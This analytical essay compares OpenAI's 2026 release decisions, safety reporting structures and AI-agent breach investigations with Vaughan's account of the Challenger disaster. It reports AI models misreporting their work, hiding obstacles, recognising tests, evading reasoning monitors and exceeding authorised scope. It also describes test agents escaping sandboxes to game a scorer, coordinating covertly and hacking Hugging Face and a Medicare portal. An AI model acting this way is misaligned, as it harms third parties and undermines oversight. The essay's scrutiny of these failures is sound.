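On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in two respects, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and it did not report its work to them well enough. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed in some tests to disclose accurately what it had done and was more deceptive than its predecessor.

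OpenAI announced the cancellation at an awkward time for its business. The announcement came one day before its annual developer conference, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) noted, and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and sold a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, but it gave up the launch of its most powerful new model when it could expect a large audience.

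Jain explained OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as a trade-off. A model that gives up at the first obstacle is safe but of little use, while one that always finds a way around obstacles may do things nobody authorised. Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models but too persistent in getting around obstacles. The NASA engineers Vaughan interviewed spoke of safety, cost and schedule in a similarly matter-of-fact way, but Jain was explaining why a model would not be released. Every engineer has to make trade-offs, so talking about them is a poor sign of declining standards.

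The flaw was also familiar. On the day of the announcement, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a study of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing only weeks earlier. In simulations, Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative more often than two of its predecessors. OpenAI had released a model that sometimes went well beyond its instructions, then refused to release the next one. Of all OpenAI's halts in 2026, this one is the most like grounding the shuttle in 1985, which NASA never did.

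Outside pressure makes it hard to know why OpenAI shelved the model. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. On the day it shelved the model, the company also apologised to Australia for its handling of an incident there. Releasing a model that misreported its own actions would have seriously embarrassed the company that week, regardless of how dangerous the model was. Vaughan's theory includes the political setting, so it would predict more caution when politicians demand it. OpenAI's decision may reflect a change in its culture or just a temporary change in its incentives. A similar decision made without outside scrutiny would be better evidence of a change in culture.

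### Releasing GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) fifty days later, on 17 November, and released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same time. Customers who would have received GPT-6.1 Astra in October therefore waited roughly two to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model. NASA's booster engineers had once held up a launch for two months, so a production culture could easily tolerate a delay of this length.

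It is hard to tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. Jain gave no figures for the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, and OpenAI's summary of its results compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last model in the line that it had released. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two performed about equally well on most alignment tests, particularly those that involve working as an agent. If GPT-6.1 Astra had become worse at staying within its authority, GPT-6.2 Astra probably reversed most of that decline.

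The results on honest reporting were less reassuring. OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it described its work, and the system card has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In September, OpenAI had cited how the model reported its work to users as one of two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company may have had good reasons for treating the new fault as less serious, since leaving out an obstacle is not necessarily as bad as misreporting an action. But it released a model that was worse in one of those two areas than the model already on sale.

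OpenAI's procedures became stricter between the two models. The day after the system card appeared, OpenAI wrote that it now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It had also begun using safety cases, the written arguments it had proposed in September. It acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases. It is unknown whether OpenAI also changed how much misreporting it would accept.

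Two other results weaken the evidence from the tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Zvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. That is plausible, though a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. The new model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. According to OpenAI's account of its safeguards, effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can spot bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The company reported both problems and said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, but monitoring, one of those safeguards, may work less well on this model than on the last.

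Competition was intense when GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Anthropic had recently released Claude Fable 5.2 and was selling shares to the public for the first time, and Google had a new model called Neon, as Zvi reported that week. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promoted the model largely on performance and price, citing a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at 5 per cent of the cost. Companies usually promote products this way, so the announcement is weak evidence of how OpenAI decided to release the model.

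OpenAI had also faced a rival's launch in September, on the day it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, so competition alone can't explain why it released GPT-6.2 Astra but not the earlier model. Either GPT-6.2 Astra was considerably better behaved or OpenAI had become willing to accept more misbehavior. Comparing the two models' scores on the same tests of scope and honest reporting would help show which.

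## Do safety findings reach the people who decide on a release?

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, test results had evidently reached someone with the power to stop a launch. Vaughan's third mechanism, structural secrecy, describes how an organisation can miss a danger that nobody is hiding. She argues that NASA's structure affected both who heard about the O-ring damage and what people thought it meant.

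### How NASA's structure obscured the danger

In Vaughan's account, the people who worked most closely on the joint rarely saw a clear warning. Some signals were mixed. A shuttle came back with damage, engineers made a fix, and several undamaged flights then suggested that the fix had worked. Other signals were weak, because the damage seemed to come from something unlikely to happen again. The soot from the cold January 1985 launch may have seemed like a weak signal, since such cold is rare in Florida. Once damage became frequent, people took it for granted and learned less from each new case.

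The Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels, should have caught what the engineers missed. Thiokol first certified its own hardware, which was then reviewed by Marshall's managers, the shuttle programme's manager in Houston, and finally the head of space flight at NASA headquarters. Anyone could attend, and reviewers were supposed to attack the engineers' reasoning. At the lowest level, engineers brought thick packages of charts and argued for whole days. Vaughan found that by the top level the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data or the doubts.

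Safety findings had to be shortened to some extent, because the shuttle had about 60,000 component parts and no senior official could sit through a day's argument about each. But people who have concluded that a risk is acceptable tend to write a summary that keeps their conclusion and drops their doubts. Senior officials asked to approve such a summary had little information that would make them question it.

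In August 1985, staff from Marshall and Thiokol briefed headquarters on the history of the erosion and recommended that the shuttle keep flying. The Presidential Commission thought the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. The briefing fits Vaughan's theory better than any theory that headquarters lacked the facts, because headquarters received the facts together with the engineers' judgement that the erosion was tolerable. Some failures to pass on information were also individual rather than structural. Marshall's managers did not report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level, even though NASA required them to.

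The safety regulators outside NASA were independent, but they inspected only at long intervals and relied on NASA's engineers to tell them what was serious. The engineers had classed the O-ring erosion as an acceptable risk, so they gave the regulators no reason to look at it. NASA's own safety staff were closer to the work but less independent. The Commission found that the safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy reported to the organisations whose work they were supposed to check. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch.

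### From tester to board at OpenAI

Safety findings at OpenAI also pass through several levels. Under the company's 2025 framework, results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from different teams. According to OpenAI's announcement of the framework, the group can recommend releasing a model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The committee can also delay a launch over safety concerns, according to Peters in *OpenAI is launching an 'independent' safety board*.

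The safety leaders who examine a model's dangers most closely only advise, while the directors, who could overrule the company's executives, have the least contact with the testing. NASA had much the same arrangement, as most large organisations do. This arrangement works if the people at the top can tell when a summary has left out something important.

OpenAI has been changing this process. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way. In November OpenAI described a safety review at each stage from research to internal use to public release, and wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" could mean that minor decisions don't need senior attention, but someone still has to decide which ones are minor. At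 NASA, the engineers' own judgement of what was serious kept the O-ring problem from reaching the regulators.

The system card is the part of this process that outsiders can see, and it can be frank. GPT-6.2's has a section on the model's failure to mention obstacles. But OpenAI writes the card for the public and releases it with the model, so it is weak evidence of what the people who approved the release had read. To find that out, an outsider would need the internal equivalent of NASA's charts, including what the testers wrote and how much of it the advisory group passed on.

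Such records would help explain what went wrong with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Employees later described the testers' concerns about sycophancy more specifically than OpenAI did in public. If the executives who approved the release also heard only the vaguer version, the warning had lost most of its content before it reached them. If they heard the specific version, they understood the warning and overrode it, and structural secrecy played no part in the mistake.

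### What Sam Altman told OpenAI's board

The best-documented information failures at OpenAI concern its board, and they look more like deliberate secrecy than structural secrecy. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that OpenAI's joint safety committee with Microsoft, then its main investor, had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about a trial of GPT-4 that Microsoft had run in India before the committee had cleared it.

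Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years, misrepresented what was happening at the company and sometimes lied outright. She also complained that he did not share key decisions in advance, including the launch of ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024).

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described a similar incident under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release. *OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff About Sam Altman* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that this was incorrect, and that Murati said no when a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times) also quotes her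 complaint about his "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another".

Musk's lawyer made what seems to be the same allegation about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Schizer, an expert witness, testified that a board cannot accept such conduct, but he assumed the lawyer's facts were true and had not investigated them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

No court has confirmed these accounts. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). OpenAI had argued that the suit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner and Murati also had a part in Altman's removal in November 2023, Toner as a member of the board that dismissed him and Murati by helping to document his conduct. But Murati then signed the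 staff letter demanding his return, so it is hard to dismiss her account as simply an opponent's.

If the two women are right, a senior executive at OpenAI misled the people meant to oversee him. Vaughan had expected to find the same thing at NASA but did not. OpenAI's reporting structure still mattered, because the directors seem to have relied on the chief executive to tell them what the joint committee had decided. An honest chief executive who misremembered the vote, or who thought the test in India unimportant, would have left them just as badly informed. A rule requiring the committee to send its decisions directly to the board would have protected the board whether or not the chief executive was honest.

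The inquiry into Altman's removal from OpenAI produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, so directors who joined later have no report to consult. Vaughan could test the Presidential Commission's conclusions because NASA's documents were in a public archive, but nobody can check OpenAI's inquiry in that way.

The board has changed since then. A non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company under an agreement with California's attorney general. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the agreement. The other two are Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

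The overlap probably helps information reach the foundation, because directors who sit on both boards hear about products and deadlines firsthand. It also means that most of the people who could stop a release on the foundation's behalf have duties to the company's investors.

### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has also repeatedly changed which staff produce its safety findings. In mid-2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a team working on how to control AI systems far more capable than people. According to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew, the team received only about 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders had resigned, and moved some of its members to similar work in other teams. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo says that only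 about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on long-term safety remained at the company by that August.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team seems to have taken over part of Superalignment's role. According to a Gizmodo timeline, OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam resigned in July, and days later the departure of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, became public. OpenAI placed Heidecke's teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also led its alignment research, and made Saachi Jain interim head of safety systems under her.

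OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI set up the team in December 2023 under its first framework, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Two years later it advertised for someone to lead the work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), and in February 2026 it recruited Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic.

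*OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had dissolved the team and spread its work among senior staff elsewhere. Goryachev, who sells advice on AI governance, links the change to the company's plan to sell shares to the public, but acknowledges that the testing continued.

There is a reasonable case for merging safety teams with the teams that build the models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said the company was training and releasing models much faster than before, which made safety work harder to coordinate. A tester who sits with the people training a model can hear about strange behaviour in the week it appears, instead of reading a summary shortly before launch. Doubts should also be less likely to get lost when they have fewer team boundaries to cross.

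The case against it is that safety staff lose their independence. Goryachev argues that when people share a duty on top of their other jobs, a deadline will usually take priority over it. OpenAI's arrangement since July also resembles the one the Presidential Commission criticised at Marshall, where safety offices reported to the people they were checking. Being close to the work did not protect NASA, because the engineers who knew the joint best had written the assessments accepting its erosion.

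Events since the reorganisation don't settle the question. Six weeks after the report about the Preparedness team, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained why. Safety concerns could evidently still stop a launch under the new structure, at least when politicians were also watching. A harder test would be a release that research leaders wanted and safety staff opposed. If both groups report to the same person, the dispute might end before the Safety Advisory Group or the board heard of it.

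The leadership turnover may matter as much as the organisation chart. On Vaughan's theory, new leaders have an advantage because they have had less time to get used to a flaw. But they don't remember the incidents that worried their predecessors, and unless they learn about them, they can't recognise a later incident as part of a pattern.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ

Former insiders have said much less about how decisions reach senior leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a comparison has to rely mainly on the companies' written policies. Under the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which applied until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision, the underlying report on the model's capabilities, and the feedback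 they had received to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors.

This rule addressed the problem of the two-page summary by requiring that the directors get the evidence as well as the conclusion. It could not ensure that they would read the evidence or have the expertise to notice what the report had left out.

Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal councils such as the AGI Safety Council review the company's response to a dangerous capability. Having several councils gives more chances to catch a mistake, but it also adds levels at which someone has to summarise the evidence for someone else, as the Flight Readiness Review did. Neither policy shows how much of a tester's doubt reaches the people who decide on a release in practice.

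### Deliberate secrecy and the law

Companies also keep some information secret on purpose. Confidentiality agreements are normal in businesses with valuable technology, but in May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released most former employees from the promise.

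Goldman also reports Kokotajlo's claims that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo had no access to the reasons behind individual decisions, and he had left OpenAI in April 2024 because he disagreed with its direction. OpenAI responded with a general statement that it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate.

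Agreements of this kind affect the public more than the people who decide on a release, since staff could still raise concerns internally. But they remove a second way for warnings to reach the board. Without the agreements, directors who hear only from the chief executive might learn of a problem from a former employee or the press.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, limits such agreements. A developer may not prevent certain employees from telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of this law. It also may not punish them for doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

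That channel lets some staff reach the board without going through the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had no such channel in 2022. It covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A tester who thought a chatbot flattered its users would probably not be covered. A quarter is a long time at OpenAI's pace of releases, so a report could reach the directors after the model had gone on sale.

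Protecting whistleblowers mainly helps against deliberate secrecy, because people must believe a danger is serious before they report it. In the years before the Challenger launch, most of NASA's booster engineers agreed that the O-ring erosion was an acceptable risk, so they would have had nothing to report. Boisjoly might have used legal protection in the summer of 1985, but by then the shuttle had been flying with damaged O-rings for years.

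### What external evaluators can see

External evaluators could notice what a company's own staff have stopped noticing, if they get enough time and access. Some told Axios in July 2026 that companies now gave them days instead of weeks to examine a model before release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). Researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage cap prevents large tests. Good tests are also expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds them, said a responsible test of whether models can exploit unknown software flaws would require buying information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

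Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these problems to companies giving access voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. An evaluator who publishes a damaging result may worry about getting access to the next model. Evaluators rely on the company for the chance to work at all, which is a greater dependence than that of NASA's outside regulators, who relied on the agency for information.

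Evaluators are better off than NASA's regulators in another respect, because they can run the model and discover a fault that the company has missed or played down. The regulators could not fire a booster to see whether its seals would hold. The UK's AI Security Institute independently tested GPT-6 Astra, but it published the results about three weeks after OpenAI began releasing the model. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but customers did not see them until then.

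An evaluator who can run a model still needs to know how the company trained it, which safeguards will surround it and how it has behaved inside the company. Only the company can supply most of this information. OpenAI's new disclosure process helps, but it covers behaviour that the company itself considers unexpected or concerning (International Business Times, *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission*, 2026). If staff have come to regard some behaviour as normal, they may never disclose it. NASA's regulators missed the O-ring erosion for the same reason.

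Testing shortly before release can also be too late. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, before any release decision. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, concluded that a badly behaved model "will cause harm during training or internal evals already". He and some other evaluators want to test models during training, which would require much closer access.

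In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Embedded evaluators could solve the problem of infrequent inspection and pick up doubts that never make it into a report. Their independence will depend on the terms, particularly whether they can look at records nobody has flagged for them and whether they can take a concern to the board or the public without the company's permission. They would also spend every day among people who regard the company's risks as normal, and might come to see them the same way. Regular rotation would help, since a newcomer is more likely to ask why everyone is ignoring an alert.

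California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to involve any. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must generally have independent evaluators test a model that could pose large-scale risks. Exceptions include cases where the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or where the developer looked for qualified evaluators in good time and found none.

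An audit can also check the wrong thing, because auditors usually compare what a company did with what its rules required. When Vaughan made this comparison for the three most controversial violations that the Presidential Commission had alleged at NASA, she found that the agency had complied. A compliance audit in 1985 might have criticised some of the paperwork on the launch constraint, but it could easily have passed the decisions to keep flying. To catch the O-ring problem, an auditor would have needed the expertise and authority to question whether the erosion was acceptable.

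## What do the investigations of the 2026 AI agent incidents show about the companies?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within about six weeks, OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside researchers each published an investigation. Their reports are the closest AI equivalent to the Presidential Commission's record on Challenger, though they cover the agents' behaviour far more fully than the decisions of the people running the test.

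### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the cyberattack abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 hacking tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents looking for ways to cheat on the tasks escaped their closed environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

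Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July agents also attacked OpenAI's internal systems and set off a security alert. Staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

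The attack on OpenAI's own systems did not contribute to the breach of Hugging Face, so OpenAI was partly lucky to discover the breach when it did. But Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server and would probably have traced the attack themselves.

### What the investigators could examine

OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons and said it was separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had left out the exact instructions it gave the agents and had included less technical evidence than Hugging Face's report of 29 July.

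The outside researchers were two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported on their six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no fee, read about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI twice invited them back when they needed more data.

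OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week. It could remove any non-public information from the text, although the three investigators wrote that the text noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The investigators could not run the research model that had led the attack, and they had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to analyse it.

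The most important limit was the list of seven questions both sides had agreed on. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test contributed. None was about decisions by people at OpenAI, and the company's safeguards, investigation and planned remedies were out of scope. The Presidential Commission, by contrast, questioned NASA's managers in public.

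Even this narrow outside inquiry produced an account of the agents' motives that differed from OpenAI's. OpenAI said the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An outside inquiry into the staff's reasoning might also have produced an account that differed from OpenAI's.

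### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem at least three times before the breach. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using OpenAI's store of software packages as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's report does not identify the team or anyone the team told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test, which were using the message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

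The agents' traffic then grew so heavy that the software store failed late on 4 July. Responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes they had found and told the store's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

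OpenAI acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI disclosed that more than a week later, in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand why communication between agents mattered.

The report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. It does not name the person who approved the restart, describe what that person had been told about the earlier warnings, or mention whether anyone argued for waiting. Vaughan spent years reconstructing decisions of this kind at NASA.

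### How long discovery and notice took

OpenAI found a second breach when it searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face. An agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament.

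Other companies had similar incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May. Bzh.life, a Ukrainian news site, reported that this was considered the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's incidents seem to have begun earlier.

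| Incident in 2026 | Event | Company's discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI and the New South Wales government | Around the start of October | Date not given | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |
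| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Date not given | Date not given | 30 July |
| Google and three companies | May | Date not given | Date not given | By late September |

About 83 days passed between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email notifying Australia. The usual figure of 84 counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for at least 29 days before telling Australia. These were different failures, because better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay.

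The New South Wales case suggests that OpenAI has since become faster. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors training models in real time and will notify those affected before it fully understands an incident (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*). But this is one case, and it happened while Australian politicians were watching the company closely.

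### Had staff come to accept the agents' behaviour?

Between 27 June and 7 July, OpenAI staff received a signal of danger, opened a security incident, investigated, and approved a return to testing. This resembles the sequence Vaughan found at NASA. The advice of 27 June is the closest match, because responders let the agents continue even though they knew the agents were using the network in ways nobody had intended.

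The restart of 7 July fits Vaughan's explanation less well, because OpenAI had first closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the software store. But it had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for such routes, much as NASA had set a limit on O-ring erosion without removing its cause.

There is also some evidence that OpenAI's staff had grown used to models that cheat. The company's report describes reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its developers did not intend, as a long-standing problem found in all leading models. Most of it is mild, such as looking up an answer on a public website. People who see mild cases every day might easily take a more serious case too lightly.

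However, OpenAI learned only from a review after the breach that such cheating had increased over the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. Staff could not have accepted this trend before they knew about it. Only two relevant decisions are known, both made within less than a fortnight, which is too few to show the repetition that Vaughan's theory requires. Staff elsewhere in the company had responded to similar behaviour that year by pausing access to a long-running model.

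The Medicare breach went unnoticed for almost two months, so nobody at OpenAI had accepted it as routine. On the available evidence, it is not a case of normalization.

### Did the schedule matter?

Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues mention a deadline, and the research model that led the attack had no release date. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken control of the software store. It may have done so because it was in a hurry or because it trusted the repair.

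OpenAI's report uses the language of trade-offs that Vaughan associated with the culture of production. OpenAI said its network restrictions "balanced security and utility", because some work required web pages or software downloads. It also said its training runs were too large for staff to make sure every task could be solved in the intended way.

Production pressure may have contributed to the breach, but the evidence for it is weak. ExploitGym's makers suspected that some of its tasks could not be solved, and OpenAI later confirmed that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking the tasks beforehand, or removing the doubtful ones, would have taken time and might have made the test less demanding. But there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI considered doing so and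 decided against it to save time.

### Where the information stopped

Structural secrecy, which can occur without anyone hiding information, fits the record better than either of Vaughan's other mechanisms. One team saw the message board in May and responders identified it again in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it in July.

OpenAI similarly concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning that the models did not behave as their developers wanted, as a failure of security, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI wrote in its report that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of incident and can require several specialist teams to recognise. A security team could reasonably see a compromised server and repair it, while a team that studied model behaviour might have been more worried that hundreds of agents, each supposed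 to work alone, had found a way to cooperate.

The company promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause or restart a test. This promise suggests that it had been unclear who could pause or restart a test, although companies often write down rules that staff already follow.

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach followed a similar pattern. Kwon said staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and so wanted to contact other technical people. They emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

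The Australian government was then slow to pass the information on internally. Services Australia's staff took about 36 hours to open the email and rated the impact as "low". The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only nine days after OpenAI sent the notice. When a ministerial aide asked whether Services Australia had involved the institute, the agency's security chief replied that staff had first focused on verifying and fixing the problem. Both organisations seem to have delayed telling senior people because their specialists treated the breach as something to handle themselves.

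OpenAI may also have delayed on purpose. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the notice. By then OpenAI's security team had known of the breach for around three weeks. If Altman also knew, he withheld it from a government he was meeting. Otherwise, news of a breach of a foreign government's website had not reached the chief executive in those three weeks, which would be a striking case of structural secrecy.

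OpenAI told Australia that it had spent the weeks after its discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That is plausible for a company searching through billions of test and training runs, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation. It was also not solely responsible for the silence, since on 18 September the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask it not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

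### Simpler explanations

Poor monitoring explains much of what happened without any theory of organisations. Forlini concluded that OpenAI's monitoring systems were inadequate because they failed to warn the researchers running the test. The company had focused on monitoring models that wrote code for its staff and paid less attention to research tests. It claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

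This explains the Medicare breach well, but the Hugging Face breach only partly. On 27 June the monitoring worked, but staff let the test continue. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) puts more weight on what happened after the warnings. An earlier alert would have helped only if the staff who received it had been readier to stop the test. OpenAI's later rule, which expects staff to pause unless they can quickly show that an alert is false, addresses this problem more directly than extra monitoring does.

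Outside suppliers also contributed. JFrog's software had flaws that nobody knew about, and another group had written ExploitGym's impossible tasks. But OpenAI had learned by 5 July that agents could take over the software store, and it still relied on the store when testing resumed.

Immature engineering is a stronger alternative explanation. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all hacked real systems during tests within a few months of one another, and METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major companies, according to The Decoder. A culture that develops inside one working group can't easily explain why companies with different leaders and structures had the same problem at about the same time. More likely, models got better at hacking faster than any of the companies improved the environments that contained them.

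This explanation is compatible with Vaughan's. The shuttle was also an immature technology, and Vaughan asked why NASA's staff did not act on the damage it produced. Immature engineering could explain why agents kept escaping at several companies, and poor communication could explain why OpenAI carried on after the warnings.

OpenAI also looks worse partly because it has published more. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company is reviewing its tests back to November 2025 and has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. Anthropic told the Australian committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar breach there.

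### Was the harm exaggerated?

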